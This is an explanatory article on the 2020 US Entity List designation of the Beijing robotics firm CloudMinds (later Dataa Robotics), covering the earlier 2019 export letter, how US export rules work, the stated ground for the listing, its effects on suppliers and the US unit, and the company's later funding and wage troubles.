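# The 2020 US Entity List designation of CloudMinds and its consequences

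## CloudMinds, US export rules and the 2019 letter

CloudMinds, later renamed Dataa Robotics, was a robotics company based in Beijing with funding from the Japanese group SoftBank. It ran robots using artificial intelligence software in remote data centres. On 22 May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add three CloudMinds entities to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with specified American goods, software or technology without a licence. The listing took effect on 5 June.

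When CloudMinds was added to the Entity List in 2020, it had already been under another US restriction for most of a year. In July 2019 the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter that stopped technology transfers from its American subsidiary to its Beijing offices. CloudMinds had also tried and failed to sell shares in New York, and it had lost money since it was founded. Any assessment of the 2020 listing has to separate its effects from those of these earlier problems.

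### The company and its robots

Bill Huang founded CloudMinds in 2015. He had worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, spent nearly thirteen years as a senior executive of the telecoms equipment maker UTStarcom, and then run the research institute of China Mobile, the state-owned operator. The South China Morning Post has reported that CloudMinds was founded in Silicon Valley, but according to the company's own papers, it first operated in Shenzhen. Both accounts have some basis, since the Shenzhen company dates from 15 April 2015 and the American one from 7 May.

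SoftBank was the largest investor, with a 35% stake, according to the Reuters report that first made the 2019 letter public, *SoftBank-backed CloudMinds blocked from exporting U.S. tech to China* (Nussey, Freifeld and Layne, 2020). CloudMinds' draft prospectus of June 2019, *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2019), lists SoftBank's Vision Fund at 35.2%, but that figure includes 41.1 million shares that the fund had a right to buy and had not yet bought. Without those shares, the fund's stake was about 22%, a little more than the Huang family partnership's 20.3%.

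CloudMinds' business idea was to move robots' processing to remote computers, because it argued that chips and storage in a robot's body could not keep up with complicated work. Each robot carried a plug-in controller, similar to a smartphone, that did the initial processing of camera and microphone data. The controller sent the results over the "nerve network", a private network that ran on ordinary mobile operators' systems but was separate from the public internet. The "cloud brain", a platform of vision, speech and movement software, then interpreted the data and sent back commands. The platform also computed a confidence score for its answers, and when the score fell below a threshold, a human operator supplied the right answer. The company used data from its robots to train later versions of the platform. Its showpiece was Cloud Pepper, a modified version of SoftBank's talking humanoid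 robot.

Engineers keep revising a robot's software after it ships, so the company's routine work involves exchanging code, fault reports, test data and configuration files among the people who maintain it. At CloudMinds, those people worked in two countries. Of 680 full-time staff at the end of March 2019, 634 worked in mainland China and most of the rest in the United States.

CloudMinds ran the cloud brain from private data centres in China and from Google Cloud in the United States, so that robots in each country had fast service without relying on servers in the other. The offices were still linked by engineering work, because both deployments ran the same system and a fault in one was quite likely to be a fault in the other. It can be inferred from this arrangement that technical data passed constantly between the offices, but the prospectus contains no measure of the traffic.

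### Structure and finances before the letter

The group's parent was CloudMinds Inc., a Cayman Islands holding company intended to make foreign investment and a foreign listing easier. It owned a Hong Kong subsidiary that sold phones and other devices and owned a research company in Shenzhen. Chinese law limits foreign ownership of telecoms services, so a separate company, Cloudminds (Shenzhen) Holdings, held the telecoms licence. Chinese individuals and funds owned its shares, but the group controlled it by contract. It brought in 58% of the group's revenue in 2018. The group had other operating companies in Beijing and Chengdu.

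CloudMinds' US unit was CloudMinds Technology Inc., a wholly owned subsidiary whose stated activities were research, development and marketing. The Robot Report's *CloudMinds files for $500M IPO for cloud-based service robots* (2019) gives the company two headquarters, in Beijing and in Santa Clara, California, but the American offices were much smaller. CloudMinds leased about 1,000 square metres of office space in California and 10,800 in Beijing. US security officials had also been reviewing the US unit's 2016 application to the Federal Communications Commission to provide international telecoms services. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) did not tell the commission until July 2020 that it and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense were no longer reviewing the application.

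The draft prospectus, which CloudMinds submitted confidentially on 11 June 2019, gives the best picture of the company before any known US restriction on it.

| US$ million | 2017 | 2018 | First quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 19.2 | 121.0 | 12.4 |
| of which cloud AI solutions | 14.3 | 72.6 | 6.7 |
| of which smart devices | 1.0 | 32.6 | 5.1 |
| of which cloud robots and services | 0.03 | 14.7 | 0.3 |
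| Net loss | 47.7 | 156.8 | 59.9 |
| of which change in fair value of financial instruments | 10.4 | 89.1 | 50.5 |
| Net loss without that change | 37.3 | 67.7 | 9.4 |

CloudMinds's net loss of $156.8 million in 2018 overstates the damage to its finances. A change in the fair value of financial instruments accounted for $89.1 million of it. Almost all of these were warrants, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a set price. When the estimated value of the shares rises, the warrants become more valuable, and the company records the increase as a loss without paying any cash. The remaining $67.7 million was a real loss. Operations used $88.8 million of cash during the year, leaving CloudMinds with $18.0 million at the end of it. The company made a gross profit of $6.4 million on sales of $121.0 million. In March 2019, it raised a further $40 million through convertible notes (loans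 that turn into shares) to keep operating.

CloudMinds was also hardly a robot company yet. In 2018, 87% of its revenue came from cloud AI solutions (devices with attached AI services, mostly for Chinese "smart city" projects) and smart devices (phones and robot controllers). Six customers accounted for 97% of revenue. One of them was the American camera maker RED, for which CloudMinds designed a smartphone, yet almost all the revenue came from mainland China and Hong Kong, presumably because the Hong Kong subsidiary made the sale to RED. An American measure against CloudMinds could therefore do little direct harm to its sales, but could do considerably more harm to its supplies and research.

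CloudMinds told prospective investors that it bought components from overseas, "such as processors", and warned that the Chinese government might put tariffs or other barriers on importing them. Several of its phones used chips from the American firm Qualcomm. The restrictions it later faced came from the United States instead.

CloudMinds had filed confidentially for a share offering on 12 April 2019 and filed publicly on 12 July, according to Renaissance Capital's *Robot revolution* (2019). It hoped to raise up to $500 million on the New York Stock Exchange. The public filing repeated the revenue and loss for 2018, as KrASIA's *SoftBank-backed Chinese robot producer CloudMinds files for USD 500 million IPO* reported. First-quarter revenue had fallen by 62.1% from a year earlier, which the company attributed to the timing of smart-city deliveries. It still expected to triple its revenue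 over the year, according to TechNode's *Cloud robotics firm CloudMinds opts for US IPO, seeks $500 million* (2019). That target was more plausible than it sounds, because revenue for the first half came to $148 million, so the second quarter alone must have brought in about $136 million. The half-year loss was still almost $100 million.

### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover everything physically in the United States, American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made products. A foreign-made product is covered if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is bound for one of a few embargoed countries. The 25% threshold applies to China and most other destinations. For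 example, a robot arm made in Taiwan and shipped to Beijing is subject to the EAR if more than a quarter of its value comes from American parts that would themselves need a licence for China. The EAR also cover certain products made abroad directly from specified US technology, whatever their American content.

Exporters can send most items subject to the EAR to most destinations without a licence, which is a specific permission from BIS. Whether they need one depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and end use. For example, an exporter can normally ship an office chair to Beijing without a licence. BIS can also add a new kind of item to its control list, as it did in January 2020 with a type of AI software for analysing geospatial imagery.

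Emailing a design to Beijing is an export, even when the recipient works for the same corporate group, since the rules give parents and subsidiaries no general exemption. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An American employer may therefore need a licence before an engineer from China can open a file in California. The January 2020 rule on geospatial software raised the same problem, as indicated by the title of a note from the law firm WSGR, *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export, Including to Foreign National Employees* (2020).

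Other controls depend on how an item will be used. An exporter needs a licence for certain items, even if they would not otherwise require one, when it knows they are for a military end use in China, which roughly means building them into military equipment or using them to make or use such equipment. In 2019, when the letter to CloudMinds was sent, this rule covered a fairly short list of products. *New Rules Restrict U.S. Exports to China* (Braverman and Wong, 2020) explains that BIS expanded the rule significantly the following spring.

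The Entity List names parties that the US government has identified as acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *US Department of Commerce designates 33 Chinese companies* (2020). For each party, BIS publishes which items need a licence and how it will treat applications. It may review them case by case or apply a presumption of denial, under which it refuses unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Most licence exceptions do not apply. A listing is public and binds every supplier of items subject to the EAR, anywhere in the world.

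BIS can do something similar in private. Several parts of the regulations, including the military end-use rule, allow it to tell a single company that it needs a licence for exports that may not otherwise need one. Exporters call this notice an "is-informed" letter. BIS does not have to publish the letter, and suppliers that have not received one can continue as before.

### The letter of July 2019

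The 2019 letter became public on 4 March 2020, about eight months later. Nussey and colleagues, who had seen a company training video and internal communications, reported that CloudMinds could no longer transfer technology or technical information from its US unit to its Beijing offices without licences. The restriction covered even information about software bugs. On this account, an engineer in Santa Clara could not describe a fault in the shared code to the colleague in Beijing who had to fix it.

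The restrictions also covered goods. Douglas Jacobson, a Washington export-control lawyer who commented on the findings, said that CloudMinds "could not even export office furniture or iPhones" to China without a licence. Under the deemed-export rule, the restrictions could also prevent the company's Chinese employees in the United States from accessing US-origin technology. A person with knowledge of the matter said that the Commerce Department had issued no licences. If that is right, the licensing requirement had in effect been a ban for most of a year.

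The restriction was narrow, however, and reportedly covered only transfers from one part of CloudMinds to another. The company did not face the broad ban on dealing with American firms that came with being on the Entity List, where the telecoms maker Huawei already was. As far as anyone has shown, a chip maker could still sell processors directly to CloudMinds in China.

The 2019 letter was probably an is-informed letter, but nobody has published the text, and a Commerce spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that the department had sent any letter. It was private, concerned a single company and covered goods as harmless as furniture, a combination that an is-informed letter produces and the general rules do not. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, pointed out that the department can impose a licence requirement on an item when it thinks that even part of the purpose is a Chinese military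 end use. That is also consistent with an is-informed letter, but Wolf was describing a power and did not say that the department had used it here. The reason for the letter remains unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume that it was the military grounds the government gave for the 2020 listing.

It is also unclear how far CloudMinds complied with the letter. One of the reporters' unnamed sources said the company did little to change how it transferred technology in the months after July. In the training video, which dates from November, about four months after the letter, employees expressed surprise and confusion about how to work when even simple technical information was restricted. Nussey and colleagues report that violations carry civil fines starting at $300,000 each, and that knowing violations carry criminal fines starting at $1 million or imprisonment. (The Export Control Reform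 Act of 2018 makes these sums maximums, though the civil fine can rise to twice the value of the transaction.) CloudMinds replied that it was fully committed to compliance and that BIS had not alleged a violation. Both the reply and the source's account could be true, since BIS may not have looked yet. But one anonymous person's recollection is weak evidence of a breach, and no public accusation supports it.

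CloudMinds received the letter during its share offering. Nussey and colleagues found no mention of it in the filings of July and September 2019, only general warnings that trade restrictions were possible. CloudMinds submitted the first public filing, *Form F-1* (2019), on 12 July. The Commerce Department sent the letter that month, but the report does not give the day, so CloudMinds may have had nothing to disclose yet. The June draft predates the letter, so it does not help settle the question. The omission is harder to excuse in the amendment of 12 September, on file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as *Form F-1/A* (2019), because CloudMinds had by then had the letter for at least six weeks. Whether the omission broke securities law is a separate question, and the SEC declined to comment.

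Investors turned down CloudMinds's offering in 2019, but the restrictions did not become public until March 2020, so the letter could have deterred them only if someone had told them about it privately. They already had enough reason to stay away from a company with heavy losses, only six important customers and a robot business that had brought in $321,000 in the first quarter.

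## What the 2020 listing said and which supplies it cut off

The 2020 listing extended the restrictions on CloudMinds from its own American subsidiary to every supplier of items subject to the EAR. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it on 22 May 2020, and it took effect on 5 June, when the government published the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's signature on the rule is dated 15 May, so the listing was not a reply to China's plan for national security laws in Hong Kong, which the country's leaders revealed on the day of the announcement. Shepardson and Freifeld (2020) reported the two events together in *Dozens of Chinese companies added to U.S. blacklist in latest Beijing rebuke*.

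The End-User Review Committee made the decision. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. To add a company, the committee must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

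### The companies on the list and the ones left off

Three of the 24 parties in the rule belonged to CloudMinds. The rule lists Beijing Cloudmind Technology Co., Ltd. with five addresses in Beijing and two aliases, Cloudminds Technologies and Daxie Technology. The other two are Cloudminds (Hong Kong) Limited, which sold the group's devices, and the parent company, Cloudminds Inc. BIS listed the parent under the United Kingdom, presumably because its address is in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. That address is the office of a corporate services firm in George Town, so it can have received few processors, but the entry also covers sales in which the parent is the buyer and the goods go elsewhere.

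BIS did not name the US unit, and could not have, because federal regulations forbid it to put a US person on the Entity List (eCFR, *Control Policy*). That rule did not cover the group's companies in Shenzhen and Chengdu, but BIS left them out too and gave no reason. One of them, Cloudminds (Shenzhen) Holdings, brought in more than half of the group's revenue in 2018.

In 2020, a listing did not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries or sister companies. An American supplier could still sell to Cloudminds (Shenzhen) Holdings, as long as no listed company was the buyer, a consignee or the end user. In practice, suppliers probably had less freedom than this, because one that knew the goods would go on to Beijing needed a licence, and a cautious one may have refused to deal with any part of the group. In 2025, BIS adopted a rule that extended listings to companies at least half owned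 by listed ones, then suspended it for a year that November. The rule would probably not have covered Cloudminds (Shenzhen) Holdings, because the group controlled it by contract and did not own it.

### The stated ground

BIS gave different reasons for different parties in the rule.

| Listed parties | Ground that BIS stated |
|---|---|
| Three CloudMinds companies, two companies of the cybersecurity firm Qihoo 360, and the Kunhai research institute | Significant risk of becoming involved in procurement for military end use in China |
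| Ten affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons | Procuring US-origin items for activities against US interests |
| Harbin Engineering University | Acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin items for Chinese military programmes |
| Harbin Institute of Technology and two Harbin companies | The same conduct, with the institute also seeking US technology for missile programmes |
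| Shanghai Nova Instruments, K Logistics and an individual, Zhu Jiejin | Procuring items for possible use in missiles and drones without the required licences |
| JCN (HK) Technology | Sharing premises with a company listed in 2015 for supplying Iran's defence industry |

The committee's legal standard covers past conduct, present conduct and the risk of "being or becoming involved" in harmful activities, but the committee found only a risk of CloudMinds "becoming involved". It did not find that CloudMinds had bought anything for the Chinese military, whereas the Harbin universities were accused of having already acquired American items for military programmes.

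Other parts of the rule are harder to reconcile with this. BIS wrote in the opening summary that the US government had determined all 24 parties "to be acting contrary to" American interests, and it later referred to the "conduct" of all 24. The press release is similarly inconsistent, as its first sentence accuses all 24 of engaging in harmful activities and its second describes them all as a significant risk.

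The specific finding is a better guide than the summary to what the committee decided about CloudMinds. The summary seems to be stock wording, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) used almost the same words about nine other parties in a separate rule published that day. The summary is not evidence that the government had caught CloudMinds supplying the army.

BIS published no facts to support the forecast. It did not name a military customer, a suspicious order or a product that worried it. Even for JCN, which was listed because of its neighbours, BIS gave a reason that an outsider could check. Kunhai's entry also contains a hint, since the institute's address is in a "National Defense Science and Technology Park", but the CloudMinds addresses contain none. The committee may have relied on intelligence that it could not release. But nobody outside the government can judge how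 strong the case was, and the law did not require BIS to invite public comment before the rule took effect.

The ground was also broad. Under the current definition, military end use covers any item that "supports or contributes to" the operation, maintenance or repair of military equipment, among other things. A robot carrying spare parts around an army vehicle workshop could qualify. A company with general-purpose robots would struggle to prove that no customer would ever use one this way.

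The law firm Baker McKenzie saw the same concern behind the listing of the 24 and BIS's expansion of the military end-use rule earlier that spring. That may help explain the timing, as BIS could have become less tolerant of the risk without learning anything new about CloudMinds.

### Confusion with the human-rights listings

The Commerce Department made two announcements on the same day, one covering CloudMinds and the other concerning human rights in Xinjiang. Some accounts confuse the two and suggest that CloudMinds had helped the Chinese government watch or repress Uighurs. Hogan Lovells' *China Entity List designations* lists the nine parties in the Xinjiang announcement, and none is a CloudMinds company. One is CloudWalk Technology, an unrelated facial-recognition company with a similar name.

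News coverage made the mistake easy. AI Business (2020) opened a report on all 33 parties with CloudMinds, then described their alleged offences as spying on Uighurs or having ties to weapons research, in a sentence that didn't specify which allegation applied to CloudMinds. Shepardson and Freifeld distinguished the two groups, but also wrote that the blacklisted companies "focus on artificial intelligence and facial recognition". *US blacklisting of Chinese high-tech firms opposed* (Fan, 2020), in the state-owned China Daily, made much the same generalisation.

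That description suits CloudWalk, but not the centre for high-pressure physics or the laser company, both of which were among the 24. CloudMinds sold vision software and worked on smart-city projects, so facial recognition may well have been part of its business, but BIS gave a different reason for listing the company.

### What suppliers could no longer send

Anyone who wants to send one of the three companies an item subject to the EAR needs a licence. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial and allows no licence exceptions. All 24 parties received these terms, and BIS used the same rule to impose a presumption of denial on the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, China's nuclear weapons complex. The academy had been on the Entity List since 1997, but BIS had until then reviewed applications to supply it case by case. On paper, CloudMinds, a robotics company that might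 one day buy for the military, therefore started under stricter terms than the academy had faced a month earlier.

A savings clause in the rule exempted some goods already in transit. A shipment that needed no licence under the old rules could continue to its destination if, on 5 June, it was aboard a carrier on its way to a port of export under an actual order. Goods still in a supplier's warehouse that morning were not exempt. Suppliers had also had two weeks' warning, during which they could still deliver whatever the earlier restrictions allowed. It is not known whether CloudMinds used that time to build up stocks.

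The listing's main effect was to restrict direct sales from American factories to Beijing Cloudmind. The 2019 letter had apparently not restricted such sales. From 5 June, a factory needed a licence to sell the company a processor, and BIS would presumably refuse it. Selling through a dealer would not have avoided the requirement, which also applies when a listed company is a consignee or the end user.

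Foreign-made parts are not always subject to the EAR. If a Japanese company makes a motor for a robot's arm, and controlled American parts account for 10% of the motor's value, it falls below the 25% threshold for China. Unless the motor is also a direct product of specified US technology, the company can ship it to Beijing without a license from BIS.

The same test can apply to an American-branded chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China. A week before it announced the CloudMinds listing, BIS had partly closed this gap for the telecoms company Huawei by bringing more foreign-made products meant for Huawei under US control, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Further Targets Chinese Firms by Amending the Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2020). BIS marks companies under such rules with a footnote on the Entity List, and the CloudMinds entries had none. CloudMinds therefore lost access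 to less of the world's chip supply than Huawei did, at least in law.

The listing changed much less for software updates. CloudMinds already needed a licence under the 2019 letter for an engineer at its US unit to email a speech software correction to Beijing Cloudmind, and it now needed one under the Entity List as well. The listing also made refusing such licences the stated policy and extended the licence requirement to the Hong Kong company. Sending the file to an unlisted company in Shenzhen would have been risky if engineers in Beijing could open it, and they probably could, since the group's offices maintained the same system.

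The letter may have remained the stricter of the two restrictions inside the United States. It could reportedly stop the US unit's Chinese employees from seeing American technology, whereas the listing named neither the unit nor its staff. Nobody has reported whether BIS withdrew the letter after 5 June.

An American hotel could still buy a CloudMinds robot, because the Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company and does not ban imports from it. DroneDJ's *DJI responds (again) to Entity List status* (2020) explained to drone owners, when the Commerce Department listed the manufacturer DJI that December, that they could keep buying its drones but DJI could not buy US technology. But if the hotel's robot broke, returning it to Beijing Cloudmind for repair would be an export to a listed company and would need a licence, even if the robot had been made in China. That is a commercial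 handicap for a business that depends on maintaining its machines.

### No supplier is known to have stopped

Legally, the listing cut off the three companies from all American goods, software and technology, except what BIS chose to license. There is no public evidence of which supplies they lost. No supplier is known to have announced that it had stopped selling to CloudMinds, and no report identifies a component that CloudMinds ran out of. Qualcomm is the obvious candidate, since several CloudMinds phones used its chips, but that doesn't show that CloudMinds lost access to them.

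The closest thing to evidence came from Xilinx, an American maker of programmable chips. It told Shepardson and Freifeld that at least one of its customers was among the 33 new additions and that it expected the effect on its business to be negligible. Xilinx did not name the customer, which could have been CloudMinds but could just as plausibly have been a university or a surveillance company. The same report mentions that Nvidia and Intel had invested heavily in the AI and facial recognition markets, but this does not establish that either supplied CloudMinds.

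Chinese commentators expected the listing to hurt both sides. Xiang Ligang, the head of a telecoms industry association, told Fan that American semiconductor companies would suffer more than the Chinese ones. The statement from Xilinx suggests otherwise, though it covers only one company. Raymond Wang, a partner at the consultancy Roland Berger, advised the Chinese companies to switch to backup suppliers. CloudMinds may have done so quietly, and the rules still allowed it to buy many foreign-made parts.

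Bill Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, told Chen and Hu in July 2020 that the sanctions had "disabled" its American operations (*Robotics start-up CloudMinds returns to China after US sanctions hurt its business*). He measured the harm in lost US orders and staff, not lost supplies. The Entity List did not forbid Americans to place orders, so any customers who left because of the listing were probably worried about future repairs, the company's reputation or further sanctions. The sanctions Huang described also included the 2019 letter, so his figures cannot be used to isolate the effect of the listing.

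### The company's reply and China's

Shepardson and Freifeld could not reach CloudMinds on the day of the announcement. When Huang spoke publicly two months later, he ruled out a US share listing and said he had never seen anything like the separation of the US and Chinese technology industries. He was complaining about the consequences of the designation and did not answer the charge that CloudMinds might buy for the Chinese military.

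Qihoo 360, which BIS had listed on the same ground, responded sooner and more combatively. It accused the Commerce Department of politicising business and research, and predicted that the listing would cause "some problems" but no significant disruption to its daily operations. CloudMinds had less reason for such confidence because its engineering was split between China and the United States.

The Chinese government objected to all 33 listings. Foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian urged Washington to "correct its mistakes" and withdraw them, the Macau Daily Times reported. The ministry also complained that the US had violated "the basic norms governing international relations" and harmed the rights of Chinese enterprises, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Much of its response defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, which addressed the human-rights listings but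 did little for CloudMinds.

Ross said only that the additions showed a commitment to stopping the use of US technology "in activities that undermine our interests". A better argument for acting on a forecast, which Ross did not make, is that BIS cannot get a processor or source code back once it has reached a military laboratory, so controls imposed only after proof will often come too late. The committee's legal standard allows for earlier action by including future risk.

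This argument justifies having a preventive power but does not show that CloudMinds was a good target for it. The government has asked the public to trust its judgement on that without disclosing the basis. China's general protest about international norms does not settle the question either, because it does not address who bought CloudMinds' products.

### Removal and the position in 2026

A listed company can ask to be removed from the Entity List by writing to the chair of the End-User Review Committee with its reasons. The committee reviews the request, and a Commerce official sends the company a written decision, which is final within the agency. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if the others vote to remove it.

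CloudMinds does not know what facts the committee relied on, which would make its case harder to argue. A company accused of one illegal shipment can produce the paperwork for it, but CloudMinds would have to reassure four departments about its future conduct, perhaps by opening its customer records and promising controls on resale. There is no public sign that it has tried.

Such requests can succeed. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed several entities from the Chinese part of the list in November 2025. BIS said it had reviewed additional information and found no significant risk of their "being or becoming involved" in activities against US interests, which is the finding CloudMinds would need.

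The parent company was still on the list in June 2026. A sanctions-screening record, *Cloudminds Inc*, shows it under the United Kingdom, with the same Cayman address and licence requirement as in 2020. The record also gives a date of May 2023, apparently when the database added the entry, since its notes give the original date of 5 June 2020. The other two companies are probably still listed too, though the evidence is less direct. BIS is not known to have removed either one, and several entities listed near them in the 2020 rule, including Harbin Institute of Technology, remained in the regulations in July 2026. The Hong Kong company is probably now in the Chinese part of the list, where BIS has moved its Hong Kong entries.

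CloudMinds later changed its name to Dataa Robotics. A name change does not lift the restrictions on a listed company, but it may make them easier to miss. The aliases that BIS published in 2020 did not include "Dataa" or "Dataa Robotics", so a supplier that checked only the new name against those entries would have found no match.

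## The US business and the company after the listing

CloudMinds had begun closing most of its American business four months before the Commerce Department announced the listing. On 24 January, Nussey (2020) reported in *SoftBank-backed CloudMinds slashes workforce amid cash burn* that the company was shutting its Silicon Valley office and moving the few remaining staff to Irvine, in southern California. It was also laying off between 175 and 225 of its roughly 700 employees in China. The listing cannot have caused these cuts, but the 2019 letter might have, since it already restricted what the US unit could send to Beijing.

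| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Commerce Department sends the 2019 letter |
| Summer 2019 | CloudMinds presents its New York share offering to investors, who respond coolly |
| 24 January 2020 | Reuters reports the layoffs and the office closure |
| 4 March 2020 | Reuters makes the 2019 letter public |
| Spring 2020 | CloudMinds receives a US pandemic loan |
| 22 May 2020 | The Commerce Department announces the listing |
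| 5 June 2020 | The listing takes effect |
| 26 June 2020 | The US unit drops its application to provide international telecoms services |
| July 2020 | The US unit becomes Harix Cloud Robotics, and Huang describes its losses |
| August 2020 | The US unit becomes Wright Robotics |

### The cuts of January 2020

Nussey's anonymous sources blamed financial problems. One said that investors at the summer presentations had not known the company and had doubted its business model. They were also wary of SoftBank because the market was turning against WeWork, an office-sharing company backed by SoftBank. An attempt to list in Hong Kong then also failed, and SoftBank's Vision Fund refused to put in more money. CloudMinds' loss for the first half of 2019 was about 50% larger than its $65 million loss a year earlier. Three sources said that many of its products were not fully commercialised.

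None of them mentioned the 2019 letter, which was still secret, and they may not have known about it. The letter gave CloudMinds a reason to shrink the American office in particular, since engineers there were of little use if they could not work freely with Beijing. The pattern of the cuts seems to support this, as CloudMinds laid off between 25% and 32% of its Chinese workforce but kept only a nominal presence in the United States.

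However, CloudMinds withdrew just as far from Japan, where the letter is not known to have restricted its business. A company short of cash and retreating to its main market would have left both countries. The letter may have hastened the American closure, but lack of money is enough to explain it.

### Huang's figures

Huang gave a different explanation in July 2020. He told Chen and Hu that CloudMinds had lost almost 75% of its US orders and 80% of its US workforce because of the sanctions. He said the company had employed nearly 100 people in the country six months earlier and now had fewer than ten.

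These figures are inconsistent. A fall from nearly 100 to fewer than ten is a cut of about 90%. If an 80% cut left fewer than ten people, there were fewer than 50 to begin with. That is closer to the 46 full-time staff outside mainland China that CloudMinds reported in its draft prospectus of June 2019. Huang may have included contractors in the larger number, or the company may have hired more Americans later in 2019.

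The pandemic loan also gives a rough idea of the unit's size. Nussey (2020) reported in December that CloudMinds had received between $1 million and $2 million under a federal aid programme a few weeks before the listing. The programme generally lent two and a half months' payroll and counted no more than $100,000 a year in salary per employee, so even $1 million suggests a payroll of about 40 people or more. But employers could base the calculation on their 2019 payroll, so the loan does not show that those people still worked there in spring 2020.

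The six months Huang referred to began in January, when CloudMinds was already closing the Silicon Valley office, and more than four months had passed by 22 May. If only a few people were moving to Irvine, as Nussey's sources said, CloudMinds must have planned most of the departures before the listing. Huang could still fairly blame "sanctions" for some of them, because the word also covered the 2019 letter.

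His claim about cancelled orders is harder to check, since he gave neither their value nor when customers cancelled them. The orders were a small part of the business. Some American customers may well have left because of the listing. Others had good reason to avoid a supplier that had just closed its main American office, and the pandemic had shut many of the hotels and shops that might have wanted a robot. The staff cuts may have caused some of the lost orders, rather than resulted from them.

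### A new name for the US unit

On 26 June 2020, three weeks after the listing took effect, the US unit told the Justice Department that it no longer wanted to pursue its application to provide international telecoms services. Two department officials, Egal and Quinn (2020), passed this on to the Federal Communications Commission. They gave no reason for the decision and did not object to the application.

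The listing is an obvious explanation for the timing, because a company the government had just called a military procurement risk was unlikely to pass a security review. But the application had been pending for four years, and its prospects were already poor because the commission had refused a similar application from China Mobile, Huang's former employer, in May 2019. A unit with fewer than ten staff may also no longer have needed the permission.

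The unit then changed its name from CloudMinds Technology Inc. to Harix Cloud Robotics Inc. in July and to Wright Robotics Inc. in August, according to California filings that Nussey found. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the unit wanted to distance itself from the blacklisted company in China. Their account is the most direct evidence that the listing hurt the American business, and the harm they described was to its reputation.

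Little seems to have changed at the US business besides its name. Karl Zhao, the head of CloudMinds' US operations, signed the filings and then appeared on LinkedIn as president of Wright Robotics. Nussey reported no sale of the business and still described it as CloudMinds' US unit in December. The new name also made no difference under the export rules.

Wright Robotics sold cloud-connected temperature scanners with facial recognition, the most advanced of which could check crowds in stations and shopping centres. The technology was probably the group's own, since CloudMinds was marketing its products as a coronavirus countermeasure at the time, and *Chinese Service Robotics Startup CloudMinds Raises $150M in Series B Funding* (Demaitre, 2021) lists temperature measurement systems among them. Wright advertised its scanners as designed in California. Its home page carried a testimonial from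 a "Sheila H.", who said she had chosen the company because it was in California and other sellers were in China.

T-Mobile sold the scanners through its marketplace for connected devices. The unit had previously been a partner of Sprint, the mobile operator that SoftBank controlled until it merged with T-Mobile in April 2020. SoftBank kept a stake in the merged company. The unit could still reach customers through one of the country's largest mobile operators months after the listing, so Huang's claim that the sanctions had "disabled" the American business was a little too strong. However, there are no public sales figures, and fever scanners are very different from the humanoid robots that CloudMinds had come to America to sell.

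It is unclear what became of Wright Robotics. In April 2021, Demaitre wrote that CloudMinds had renamed its American units "Wright Robotics and T-Mobile US", apparently mistaking the shop for the product.

### State money and another failed share listing

American investors had already turned Huang down when he ruled out a US share listing in July 2020. They showed little interest in the summer of 2019, when the letter was still secret, but some later accounts blame Washington. Demaitre's article says the trade conflict blocked the offering, and The Wire China connects its cancellation to American scrutiny of the company's technology transfers. The letter could still have affected the offering, since CloudMinds would probably have had to disclose it to complete the sale, but nobody has reported that this was why the company gave up.

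Huang now wanted to move to Shanghai and list on the city's new Nasdaq-style board. This plan also predated the Entity List decision, at least in outline, since one of Nussey's sources had said in January that CloudMinds hoped to list in mainland China.

The Entity List decision may even have helped the company raise money at home. Two people told Nussey that a state-backed fund in Shanghai had bailed it out by December 2020, as part of a government effort to support "such firms", which seems to mean firms on the American blacklist. In April 2021 CloudMinds announced that it had raised more than 1 billion yuan ($153 million) in a round led by Shanghai Urban Construction Investment and Guosheng Group, two investors with ties to the Shanghai government. The round may have included the bailout money.

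CloudMinds later adopted the English name Dataa Robotics, which sounds similar to its Chinese name, 达闼. Its fundraising went well for another two years. Qiao (2025), in *Chinese Robot Unicorn Dataa Denies Shutdown Rumors, Says It's Navigating Tough Times*, put its valuation after a 2023 funding round at 22.3 billion yuan ($3.1 billion), then the highest of any private Chinese robotics company. Dataa had by then raised over 5.4 billion yuan in six rounds. The Chinese science ministry also chose it in 2023 to build a national cloud robotics platform. So three years after the listing, Chinese investors and officials still thought the company could succeed without free access to American technology.

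Li reports in *Chinese humanoid robot unicorn Dataa Robotics in turmoil despite fresh partnership deal* that Dataa's 2023 plan for a second attempt to list in Hong Kong stalled after an important industrial fund in Nanjing paused its approval over concerns about the company's progress in commercialising its products. The American investors had a similar commercial concern four years earlier.

### Unpaid wages and liquidation

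In early 2024, Dataa began paying staff late. It halved monthly salaries above 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), then stopped paying them, along with social security contributions. Some employees signed agreements to accept their wages later and, by Li's account, received nothing.

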